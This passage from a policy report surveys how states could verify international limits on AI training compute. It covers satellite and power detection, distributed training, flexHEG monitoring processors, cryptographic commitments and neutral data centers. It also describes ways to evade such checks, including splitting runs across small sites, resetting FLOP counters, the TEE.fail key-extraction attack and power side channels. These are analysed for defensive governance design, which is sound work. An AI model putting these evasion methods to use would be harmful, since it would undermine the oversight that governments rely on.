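| Those flagged by both methods | 64% | 400 |
| Those flagged by either method | 96% | 39,600 |

Investigators who can visit only a few hundred buildings would have to choose those that show both signals, and would miss more than a third of the hidden sites. With more analysts, they could start from the longer list and use customs records or informants to shorten it.

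Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling equipment and power use as independent evidence, an assumption that is reasonable for large sites but weak for small ones. For both methods, their examples of ordinary buildings that resemble a data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents include hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A supermarket with many refrigerators has chillers on its roof and uses power all night. If electricity records also flagged half of the 20,000 ordinary buildings flagged by satellite, the short list would contain 10,000 buildings instead of 400. Whistleblowers and sales records would help more at this size, since a supermarket has no reason to buy AI chips.

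Even good evidence from outside usually leads to a request for an inspection. Satellites also cannot detect undeclared chips inside a declared data center. Baker recommends that inspectors search for undeclared items there and compare each building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do.

Military exemptions complicate the search for hidden sites. If satellites revealed an undeclared data center on an army base, the government could say it was exempt, and the other parties would have no way to prove otherwise. A list of exempt sites, drawn up when the agreement began, would remove this excuse, but armed forces would have to reveal the locations of data centers they might prefer to keep secret.

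### What deliberate concealment changes

The limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents applies to owners who don't try to hide their data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners do try, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain, partly because governments don't publish what their intelligence agencies can find.

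Even the largest hidden site in this range would stay below a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for 90 days, but it would pass it in about ten months, so the most permissive proposals still need a way to find a hidden data center within months. Stricter proposals would need a way to find sites far smaller than satellites can reliably distinguish.

Progress may be easier on the other two tasks, so Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that most research should go into detection. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone found a violation.

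### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also divide one training run among several data centers, each too small to attract attention. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, instead of exchanging updates after every step.

The updates for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B total 810 gigabytes, which take about 11 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. If each training step took a minute and the sites training the model together exchanged updates after every step, their chips would be idle more than 90% of the time. Exchanging updates only after every 100 steps would reduce that to about 10%.

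The copies drift apart more when exchanges are less frequent, so the developer may need more computation to get an equally good model. Better methods can reduce both effects, but each effect makes the run longer or increases the number of chips it needs.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect publicly tested training over long distances with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. The company used up to 112 H100s on three continents and reported that the chips spent at least 83% of the time computing. The run required about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. It showed that the approach can work, but it is weak evidence about how efficient a run hundreds of times larger would be.

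If splitting a run across sites wastes a quarter of the chips' output, a developer would need about 13,300 H100s in total to match 10,000 in one building. The table compares three arrangements, using assumed chances of finding each site.

| Arrangement | Power per site | Chance of finding each site | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | 90% | 90% |
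| 13 sites of about 1,000 chips | 1 megawatt | 10% | 75% |
| 133 sites of 100 chips | 0.1 megawatts | 1% | 74% |

In this example, each additional site is another chance for discovery, which limits how much splitting the run helps the developer. But satellites may have almost no chance of recognizing a site of 100 chips. If the chance were 0.1% per site instead of 1%, the chance of finding at least one of the 133 sites would drop to about 12%. Finding one site would also expose only a small part of the run, unless its records or staff led investigators to the others.

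An agreement that limited only the size of each data center might not prohibit spreading work on one model across several sites. The limit would have to apply to the sites' combined computing, much as the new US export rule counts linked data centers together.

Splitting a run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. In the example, the developer needs 3,300 more chips than for a single site, and an accurate chip registry would show all 13,300 as unaccounted for. Someone who compared factory records with the chips in declared data centers could notice the shortfall without finding the buildings. For small sites, tracking chips from the factory onward is therefore a better defense than trying to find the buildings later.

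## A monitoring processor on every new AI chip

If governments have to track AI chips from the factory anyway, the factory could attach a monitor to each one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls such a monitor a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small processor would observe the AI chip's work, and an enclosure around both would detect tampering. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, commissioned three reports on the idea, of which this is the first.

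David Dalrymple, one of the four authors, originally imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The group gave up that degree of privacy because a chip can't detect malicious intent, and nobody could trust new hardware to be flawless until it had been widely used. Early versions would therefore need physical inspections and a record of owners.

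### The processor and its enclosure

The "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data center. It could see the data and instructions that the chip receives and sends, and encrypt whatever leaves. It would also hold a secret key for signing statements about the chip's work. The owner would decide whether to share these statements, though a government could demand them.

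The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. It recommends starting with the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Other companies can make replacement cards, so the AI chip itself would not need to be redesigned.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the owner promises. If the owner only reports past use and inspectors visit regularly, the enclosure need only show signs of tampering. If the owner guarantees future behavior, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker gets through. For example, sensors could detect a break in a fine mesh of wires in the enclosure's walls, then wipe the secret key and send a destructive surge of electricity through the chip.

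### From a chip's arithmetic to a signed claim

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or the training methods. The claim would reach the verifier in these steps:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory. Its guarantee processor creates a session number and sets a counter to zero.
2. The processor counts the operations that its chip performs.
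3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log of all the operations that could have contributed to the data, with a separate count for each chip.
4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own. If both logs have a count for the same chip, it keeps the higher one.
5. When training ends, a processor adds up the counts behind the finished weights. If the total is below 10²⁵, it signs a certificate that says so and gives no other details.
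6. The verifier checks the signature against the device's public key.

The separate counts prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the correct total is 3,000. With only a running total, chip A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A log with entries for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips normally exchange in a large run.

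A developer might stop a run just below the limit, save the weights and load them into a new session as if they were ordinary data. The count would then start again from zero. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors vouch for large inputs, or that processors accept them only if their hashes have been on record for several months. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would take well over two years.

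The certificate covers only one model. To show that it trained no larger model, the developer would have to account for the rest of its chips' time, much as in Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting. Guarantee processors would help because they could also certify that a chip had been idle. But they can't certify anything about chips that lack them, so the value of the developer's claim depends on how many such chips the developer might have.

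### Which chips to equip, and whether to block their use

The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), distinguishes targeted deployment of the processors, on chips of particular concern, from comprehensive deployment, on all new data center chips. In both cases the processors could either report how owners use the chips or block forbidden uses.

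| Deployment | Function | What it can assure | What it can't assure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Reporting | Training at known sites stayed within the limits | That nothing forbidden happened elsewhere |
| Targeted | Blocking | The equipped chips will also obey the rules in future, and models can't leave them for unapproved chips | That the owner has no other chips |
| Comprehensive | Reporting | Nearly all new data center chips obeyed the rules | That missing chips obeyed them too |
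| Comprehensive | Blocking | Even smuggled chips refuse forbidden work | That the blocking has no flaws, or that older chips obeyed the rules |

Targeted reporting would be the easiest place to start. Even a few equipped chips could run safety tests on a finished model and certify the results to other countries. But blocking adds little protection against a developer willing to break the rules openly, because they could move the work to unequipped chips. Blocking is more useful for keeping a model's weights inside an approved group of chips.

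Reporting works only if other states can punish an owner who stops reporting. A government could also hide chips and say it had lost them. If 0.5% of a state's million H100s went missing in a normal year, the government could probably hide 5,000 without attracting much attention. Under the opening section's assumptions, those chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need regular license renewals to keep working, so that the authorities could refuse to renew the licenses of missing chips.

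Comprehensive blocking would solve the problem of missing chips, but only for rules that a processor can check, such as a limit on FLOP. A processor cannot check compliance with a ban on cyberattacks, because a model that searches software for weaknesses does the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them.

States would also have to agree on who could change the rules. In one version, every major state signs each update, and chips lock if the update expires before the next one is ready. A state that had secretly disabled the lock on its own chips could then refuse to sign, which would disable its rivals' chips. To prevent this, the system could let a smaller group of states extend the existing rules. But then a few states could agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for themselves.

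### Coverage from the factory onward

The parties would first have to define an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie consider the 2023 US export rule a useful precedent because people evading it turned from legal loopholes to smuggling, which suggests that it covered the right chips. An international body would have to revise the definition as technology changed. The chips could not enforce this revision themselves, since a country with its own factories could start making chips without guarantee processors.

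Monitors would also need to check that factories make the processors correctly. Factory machines could be locked to the agreed design, and a separate organization could test the finished processors. Each group of states would keep observers in the factory. Inspectors would take one device in a thousand for detailed testing. Chip buyers would receive randomly selected devices, so nobody could arrange to buy a sabotaged batch.

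If a thousand devices were sabotaged, inspectors using the sampling formula for declared chips would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. With ten sabotaged devices, the chance would be only 1%. The sampling would therefore protect well against large forbidden training runs, which need many chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, since one sabotaged device might be enough to copy the weights out of the system.

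Once chips are made, a registry would record them, along with data centers, chip factories and some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would visit a random selection of these to look for tampering, missing chips and unregistered clusters. Location checks like Nvidia's could reduce the number of visits. Aarne and Petrie think a system could do without a registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and always blocked violations, and if too few chips lacked the devices to be a concern. They don't expect a system to meet these conditions at the start.

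#### Chips that already exist

A registry that began with new chips would miss the millions already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these based on chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registers. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily because a small number of multinational companies own most of the chips, keep them in large data centers and already have to maintain records for export controls. Ideally, owners would then send some of these chips back for retrofitting.

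If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured in 2026, and every new chip had a guarantee processor, older chips without one would make up 38% of capacity after one year and 6% after three. But those older chips would still be nearly as fast as before, and better algorithms would let them train more capable models, so they would be no less dangerous even as their share fell.

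#### Consumer graphics chips

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt gaming chips, although the best ones are not much weaker than data center chips for AI. They doubt that enough of these chips exist for a large secret cluster, and a buyer who collected a substantial share of them would be conspicuous. Adding monitoring processors to new consumer chips would also do little about the ones people already own, which would be impractical to recall.

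Small groups could still use consumer chips to run or fine-tune a model. According to the flexHEG proposal, this would rarely be a serious threat, because flexHEG would keep these groups from obtaining the weights of powerful models. Like other controls on chips, this protection fails if developers publish the weights.

#### How much unmonitored computing is tolerable

Aarne and Petrie admit that perfect coverage would be "practically quite difficult" to reach. No census could prove that a government had no secret data center, partly because the government might pressure companies to falsify their records. But Aarne and Petrie think the amount of uncovered computing power could become comparable to that from other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

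They consider this tolerable because they want to govern the most capable models of the day, which will keep needing more compute. Better algorithms help developers with a million chips as well as those with a few thousand, so the larger developers should stay ahead and could use their models to build defenses against the dangers that smaller developers create.

Many proposed agreements instead set a fixed limit because they assume that any model above it could be catastrophic. Being ahead would not help much if a single hidden training run could cause a disaster that nobody could defend against. The paper's argument therefore works better for an agreement meant to manage competition than for one meant to prevent a particular kind of model from existing anywhere. It also works better when the violators are criminals than when they are governments, which can collect more chips and hide them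 better.

### Military sites and weapons

A flexHEG system would not have to fully exempt military data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some of them could use chips with the monitoring processor while staying disconnected from outside networks. Only a short signed statement would leave the site, for example that no training run had exceeded the agreed limit. Rivals would not learn what the work was for. This is a much smaller concession than managed access, but both sides would have to trust the hardware that produced the statement.

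The same approach could work for other sensitive sites. A biology laboratory might use AI chips to analyze data on dangerous pathogens and want to show that it isn't training a powerful model on that data. Guarantee processors could support the claim if the laboratory also ensured the data could not leave the building. Processors in DNA synthesis machines could block the production of known dangerous sequences.

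Weapons are harder to verify. States might want proof that a drone requires human approval before it attacks, or that its software respects certain laws of war. Aarne and Petrie call this speculative. Someone would have to turn the commitment into a rule that a chip can check. The owner would also have to show that the monitored chip really controls the drone, without revealing too much about the rest of the weapon. Even then, an army could replace the chip with an unrestricted one when a war began.

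#### Why civilian coverage could help

If monitors checked only military sites, a government could obey the rules there and do the forbidden work in a nominally civilian data center. Monitoring all civilian chips would make this harder. For instance, ordinary chips could block the training of models on certain biological data, so that such training could happen only in a few controlled laboratories. Monitors could then concentrate on those laboratories and ask narrower questions.

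Guarantee processors could also control transfers of models by encrypting a civilian model's weights so that only approved chips in known civilian data centers could run it. This would prevent an army from copying the model and fine-tuning it on exempt chips, one of the cheapest ways to benefit from a military exemption.

A monitored chip would have trouble detecting whether it was flying a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was delivering packages or dropping bombs. Monitoring civilian chips also reveals nothing about what an army does with its own chips that lack the monitoring processor. Aarne and Petrie think intelligence agencies might find the relevant military sites, but the problem of checking what happened inside would remain.

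#### Guarantees for a state that is behind

A government might also fear that a rival will use legal, safe AI to gain a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie discuss two kinds of reassurance. In a balance-of-power guarantee, the leading state would accept limits on its training or computing capacity, share its models, or let others veto large training runs. In a sovereignty guarantee, it could keep its lead but would promise not to use AI to threaten other states, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

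The leading state would prefer the second arrangement. Verifying it could require monitoring the leading state's entire research system, since some future technology might defeat a nuclear deterrent in an unforeseen way. The trailing state would also lose power to insist on compliance as the gap grew, so it has good reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee early.

### When cheating would pay

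The authors use a simple model to ask whether two rival states would keep an agreement. It gives a value of 1 to keeping the agreement and 0 to either losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe. If one state cheats, the other eventually finds out and both start racing. The value of cheating is then:

**value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance that the first cheater wins**

Suppose each state values keeping the agreement at 1 and winning a race at 1.5, and thinks a race has a 10% risk of catastrophe. If cheating first gives it a 60% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, so the state should keep the agreement. At an 80% chance, cheating would be worth 1.08, so the state should cheat. The break-even chance is about 74%.

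The 10% risk is loosely based on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The paper assumes an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that. Above some level of risk, cheating would never be worthwhile, even if victory were certain. The paper gives this level as 1 divided by the value of winning, but its formula implies 1 minus that figure, or about 33% in the example.

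The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the break-even chance would fall to 56%, so even a small head start would make cheating attractive. The model also treats losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 in the original example, the break-even chance would fall from 74% to about 68%.

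Coverage affects a cheating state's chance of winning the race. If monitors detect a violation immediately, the two states start almost even. But a state with a large hidden or exempt cluster could build a lead before anyone noticed. A leading state might also refuse to join. If it already had an 80% chance of winning, the agreement would have to be worth more than 1.08 to it, so its rival might need to offer a concession.

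The paper concludes that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on blocking. If one side stopped reporting, the other could respond immediately, whereas if one side got around the blocks, its rival's chips would still be restricted. The danger of reporting is that both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready for a race if the agreement collapsed.

### Readiness in 2026

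Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the data centers they were planning for the rest of the decade. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed it among plausible technologies that need more research and lack working prototypes. There is a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but it is far from a complete system with a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

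Chipmakers might take one to four years to build the processor into leading AI chips. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, the system would cover most frontier development between 2030 and 2034. It would take longer if sales of new chips slowed.

Retrofitting could take two to four years if the parts prove easy to add to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside research project to develop a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. That is cheap compared with building a large data center, but it excludes the cost of equipping millions of chips. A retrofitted processor would also be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one built into the chip.

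The enclosure is another obstacle. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without giving attackers a way in. Repairs are difficult if nobody may open it. Petrie and Aarne think that national governments can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though nobody outside those governments knows what this would cost per device. The cost per device matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips, and secretly breaking into that many is much harder than breaking into one in a laboratory.

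### Back doors and distrust of the maker

A back door is a hidden way around a device's security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a back door added during design or manufacturing a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because it could affect an entire production run. Experts have long suspected the US National Security Agency of something similar, deliberately weakening two American encryption standards.

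Publishing the design would let outsiders look for back doors and compare the design with detailed images of randomly chosen processors. But they might still miss a subtle weakness, especially in the enclosure, which is harder to analyze mathematically than software. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that some states would insist on designing parts of the system jointly, with each side justifying every choice.

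Rivals that couldn't cooperate so closely could each supply a processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors' results differed. They would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted to protect the part that compares the results. They could put one side's enclosure inside the other's, or each side could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open.

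Even a secure design could give its maker too much power. If American companies could switch off chips in other countries, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that those countries would resist, whatever the official purpose. Limiting the processors to reporting, or requiring several governments to approve any shutdown, would avoid this problem. To join a comprehensive system, China would have to put the same processors in Huawei's chips and let foreign observers into the factories that make those chips.

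## Verifying classified computing without revealing it

The flexHEG proposal depends on new hardware, and rival governments would have to trust whoever made it. In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). Its plan relies on security features some chips already have and on simpler devices elsewhere in the data center. The plan is meant to work even for armed forces and intelligence agencies. If it did, an agreement could cover their data centers instead of exempting them.

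### Four pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues deliberately plan for difficult conditions. They assume that:

1. Developers can split a training run among distant data centers with little loss of efficiency.
2. Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
3. Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. Future treaties may have to apply detailed rules even to that work.

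Each assumption rules out an easier way to monitor compute. Monitors can't ignore small data centers, because training runs can be split up and algorithms can improve. Secrecy prevents inspectors from reading the code and data, and a treaty that covers secret work can't avoid that problem by exempting it.

A method that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But if long-distance training turned out to be inefficient, this caution would have led states to pay for monitoring thousands of small sites that posed little danger.

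### Committing to data without revealing it

The plan relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment lets someone fix a piece of data now, reveal it later, and prove that it hasn't changed. It is usually a hash, the kind of short code that Shavit's scheme uses for snapshots of a model's weights. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into 64 characters. Capitalizing the "h" in "hello" changes the first eight from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

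Suppose a state has 20,000 chips in a secret cluster and wants to commit to that number without revealing it. Hashing the number alone would not hide it, because a rival could hash every number up to a million within seconds and look for a match. The state therefore hashes the number together with a long random number and gives the rival only the result. If the state later reveals both numbers, the rival can hash them and check that the result matches. The state can't later claim that the number was 3,000, because it would need another random number that produced the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

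A commitment is also small. A 32-byte hash is enough to commit to the 810 gigabytes of weights in a model like Llama 3.1-405B. A data center could therefore commit to records of nearly everything it does, and its rival could choose a few to check afterward. The owner wouldn't know in advance which ones, so all of them would have to be genuine.

A commitment shows that the data haven't changed since the owner made it. The data could already have been false at that point, so the rival also has to trust the equipment that produces the commitment.

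### A data center that neither side controls alone

The inspected state still has to reveal its data somewhere. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center, which both sides would inspect and jointly control. The check would have six steps:

1. Inspectors examine the equipment in the state's own data center, and sensors then watch it for tampering.
2. While the chips work, the equipment produces commitments to the code, the data and the results. The state keeps the data and sends its rival the commitments.
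3. The state later sends the data, in encrypted form, to the neutral data center.
4. Computers there hash the data and compare the results with the earlier commitments. A mismatch means that the state has changed something.
5. The same computers run the rival's tests on the data, for instance to add up the FLOP in a training run.
6. Both sides learn whether the state kept the rules, and the computers delete the data.

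The rival has secrets to protect too. If the inspected state knew exactly how the rival tested models for dangerous abilities, it could train a model to pass the tests. The neutral data center therefore has to hide each side's data from the other.

The center would probably be in a country not closely aligned with either side, and nothing would normally enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the computers' memory if someone attacked the building. With several such centers in different countries, no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

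A neutral data center for spot checks could be fairly small. It would need about 200 H100s to rerun 1% of the work of 20,000 military H100s. Rerunning 1% of the work of a country's 1 million chips would take 10,000 chips in a 10-megawatt facility.

A check after training may come too late, because the state may already be using the model. Harack and colleagues suggest encrypting the finished model with two keys, one from the state and one from its rival. The rival would release its key only after the model had passed the check. This would keep a forbidden model out of use, but it would also let the rival delay a legitimate military system by disputing the results. Armed forces would probably reject this arrangement for any system they might need in a crisis.

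Some results may be too ambiguous for software to settle. A human assessor could then study the data inside the neutral center and send out a single yes-or-no answer. An assessor's memory can't be wiped afterward as a computer's can, so Harack and colleagues consider barring assessors from government and AI jobs for some years, or even keeping them in isolated quarters, though they think isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

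This design could check only rules that software can test on digital records. Models that use the internet while they work are a problem, because they can exchange data with websites that no monitor controls.

### Commitments from existing chips

Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, is one way to produce the commitments. The chip runs a program in a protected area that even the data center's owner should not be able to read. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement about the code it is running. Two rivals could each approve the code, supply secret data and see only the result.

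Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips already have this feature, so Harack and colleagues think governments could introduce it quickly for an important part of the world's AI compute. Nvidia advertises that Blackwell chips can use it in large clusters at close to normal speed. Older chips would need another method.

The main doubt about confidential computing is its security. It normally protects a customer's data from hackers or a cloud company's staff, but under a treaty the attacker could be a government that owns the building and has months to work on the machines. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the H100's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

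Later research has strengthened this doubt. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described TEE.fail, an attack on servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted secret keys and could forge statements that a program was running in a protected area. They showed that the attack could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, which work alongside those processors. A state therefore couldn't rely on confidential computing alone in its rival's building. The technique is more promising in the neutral data center, where both sides would watch the hardware.

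Power meters can also be a security risk. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who measures a chip's power draw 1,000 times a second can extract data from an AI model despite confidential computing. A sensor precise enough to detect hidden training might therefore also be useful for spying. Harack and colleagues think averaged readings would be much safer, but still suggest analyzing them only under the same privacy protections as the other data.

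### Commitments from the network

The alternative is to install new devices on the network connections in the data center. Each device would record the traffic, give the owner a full copy and send the rival only commitments. This would work whether or not the AI chips had confidential computing.

Such a device would also be easier for a rival to trust than an AI chip. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to check them all without destroying the chip. Even if inspectors destroyed a few chips and found nothing wrong, the rest could be different. A network device can use simpler chips from older factories, which inspectors could examine or the two sides could make together.

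Harack and colleagues think verification devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, whereas new features inside the chip would take years. They are less confident about large-scale network recording, and say many questions about its difficulty, cost and timing are unanswered. Chips that work closely together exchange too much data to record everything, so the devices would probably record only the data entering and leaving each group of dozens or hundreds of chips.

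Larger groups would make recording cheaper but could hide more computation. Under the opening section's assumptions, a group of 72 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, and a group of 500 about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The larger group could therefore break the strictest proposed limit without leaving a trace outside the group. It is also unclear whether trustworthy devices would be fast enough not to slow the data center down. Cankaya and colleagues designed a recorder in 2026 to try to solve these problems, but they have not yet built it.

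| | Confidential computing | Network recording |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Some recent AI chips | New devices on network connections |
| What the rival must trust | The chipmaker and the secret key in each chip | Devices that it has inspected or helped to build |
| Time | Could start soon on suitable chips | Perhaps months for the devices, unknown for large-scale use |
| Cost | Some loss of speed, which depends on the chip | Unknown |
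| Main open problem | Attacks by an owner with physical access | Speed, and traffic that bypasses the devices |

States could use both methods at once, so a cheater would have to defeat two systems with different weaknesses. But both methods would send secret data to the same neutral data center, and a break-in there would expose the data regardless of how the state had produced its commitments.

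### Keeping AI away from other secrets

Inspectors may notice things that have nothing to do with AI, so Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI data centers beside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons. In an ordinary data center, inspectors see the layout, machines and cables they came to inspect. A government would find the visit much harder to accept if the next room contained a command post.

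A government can follow this advice now, without a treaty or its rival's consent. Doing so is cheapest before construction, since moving a finished data center would be expensive. The advice may conflict with military needs, because a commander may want the computers close to the people and weapons that depend on them. Even a separate building has a known address, which makes it a target in a war.

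### Data centers in containers

For armed forces that need to hide their chips, Harack and colleagues suggest putting small data centers in standard shipping containers:

1. Engineers from both sides examine the chips and wiring at a joint facility. They work together, because either side could tamper with the equipment if it were alone with it.
2. They close the container and switch on sensors and the devices that produce commitments.
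3. The owner moves the container to a secret place. Its messages pass through the owner's network, which hides where they come from.
4. The container keeps answering coded messages from the rival. If it is silent for longer than the agreed time, the owner has to bring it back for inspection.

At 100 H100s per container, the 20,000 exempt chips in the earlier example would fill 200 containers. One container could do little training alone, but 32 linked together could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so monitors would also need to check the traffic between containers.

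The sensors could give away a container's location. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and see when each container's sensors reacted. Seismic waves travel at roughly 6 kilometers per second, so a reading accurate to one second would give the container's distance from the source to within about 6 kilometers. With times recorded only to the nearest minute, the error could be 180 kilometers. Less precise sensors would therefore help hide the container, as would shielding and a rule that the rival never sees the raw readings.

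Repairs are also difficult, because nobody may open the container without inspectors present. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a container that started with 100 would have about 90 left after two years. The owner could install spare chips or make more trips to the joint facility, but each trip would temporarily take computing power away from the armed forces.

Armed forces might still refuse to commit to every piece of data. Harack and colleagues describe a weaker agreement, in which containers could run only finished models and most training would happen in large data centers at known locations. Each side could watch the other's training closely. An attacker could destroy those data centers but probably not all the hidden containers, so it would gain less by striking first.

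That arrangement assumes that a country gains power over its rival far more by training models than by running them. This was easier to believe before developers began to improve results by using more compute at inference. A country with enough containers might gain a large advantage without training anything new.

Harack and colleagues call the container proposal highly speculative. Its dependence on regular contact seems especially awkward for armed forces, since a container would also lose contact if an enemy jammed its signals or its owner stopped transmitting to avoid detection. A rival couldn't easily tell either from cheating, and the doubt would arise when tensions were already high.

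### What a rival would still learn

Even if every device worked, a rival would know how many chips it had inspected, what type they were and how they were connected. It would also know when a container lost contact or came back for repairs. If busy chips produced more commitments, a sudden increase might reveal that the owner was preparing a military operation. The owner could prevent this by sending commitments at a constant rate.

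The test results could also leak information. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can identify one number among a million. A rival could hide unrelated questions in its tests, for example about what the army's training data covers. The inspected state could review most of the test code, but the rival would want to keep parts of it secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that the inspected state could run its own checks on the hidden parts or ask a human assessor to inspect them. An agreement could also limit the number of tests.

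These losses of secrecy would be fairly small. An army that accepted this kind of monitoring would reveal the size of its cluster, but it would also give its rival evidence about how the army used its chips. Under a blanket exemption, the rival would learn less and would have to plan for the worst.

### Why weapons are harder to verify

Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify several kinds of agreement, both at the time of the report and after five years of serious effort:

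| Example | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centers | No | Yes |
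| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits are that a state has to accept some risk that others will misuse what it shares.

A data center is a good subject for verification because it stays in one place. Both sides can examine the equipment before it starts running, and sensors can monitor it afterward. The data center's own records can show whether it follows many useful rules, such as a limit on training compute.

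A drone or missile moves and may have to work without contact with its owner. Constantly transmitting evidence could help an enemy find it, and a close inspection could expose its design. Many important rules also depend on the situation. An attack on a soldier may be legal until the soldier surrenders, but the weapon's software might perform nearly the same computation before and after the surrender.

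Harack and colleagues also expect governments to resist detailed monitoring of how they use weapons, but to be somewhat more willing to accept limits on what they build in peacetime. An agreement could therefore restrict how a model was trained in a data center before an army installed it in a drone. It would offer much less assurance about what the drone did in battle or whether a human approved the attack.

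### How much depends on hardware that does not exist

Verifying classified computing in data centers without revealing it depends on a great deal of work. Harack and colleagues warn that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable. Their estimate of a few years counts from when governments begin serious work. By late 2026, the United States and China had announced no plan to build a neutral data center together.

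That neutral data center is the weakest part of the design, and Harack and colleagues call it "a major crux for the future of AI verification". It would contain secrets from two rival governments, so other states would have strong reasons to break in. Harack and colleagues say construction could begin immediately, but that nobody has publicly shown how to make such a data center secure enough. They add that no civilian AI data center is believed to be safe from a determined attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

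Scher and Thiergart had raised the same concern in 2024, when they called computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". They also doubted that existing chips could resist well-resourced governments. Aaron Scher contributed to both reports, though not every contributor to the Oxford report endorses all of its claims. Both reports conclude that verification is feasible if governments want it enough, but Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on the years of research that most methods still need.

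Some of that research can start before there is a treaty. Companies and universities could develop network recorders in public and pay outsiders who find flaws in them. Harack and colleagues favor open development because even the most capable governments might miss something on their own.

Even with better hardware, states would still need to work out what to test for. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of evaluating AI models is still young, so a test run perfectly in a neutral data center might still miss a dangerous ability. Counting the FLOP in a training run is much simpler, so states could probably verify a limit on training compute well before they could verify a ban on models with particular abilities.

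Even a perfect verification system could not show what chips outside it were doing. Harack and colleagues consider a case in which perfect verification covers only 80% of a rival's computing, and conclude that how much a state should worry depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the rival had 1 million H100s, the 200,000 unverified chips could do far more computation in 90 days than was needed to train Llama 3.1-405B. States might accept that gap in an agreement meant to build confidence, but not in one meant to prevent such a training run anywhere.

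## A treaty that covers nearly every AI chip

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the fullest plan for keeping a dangerous kind of model from existing anywhere. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

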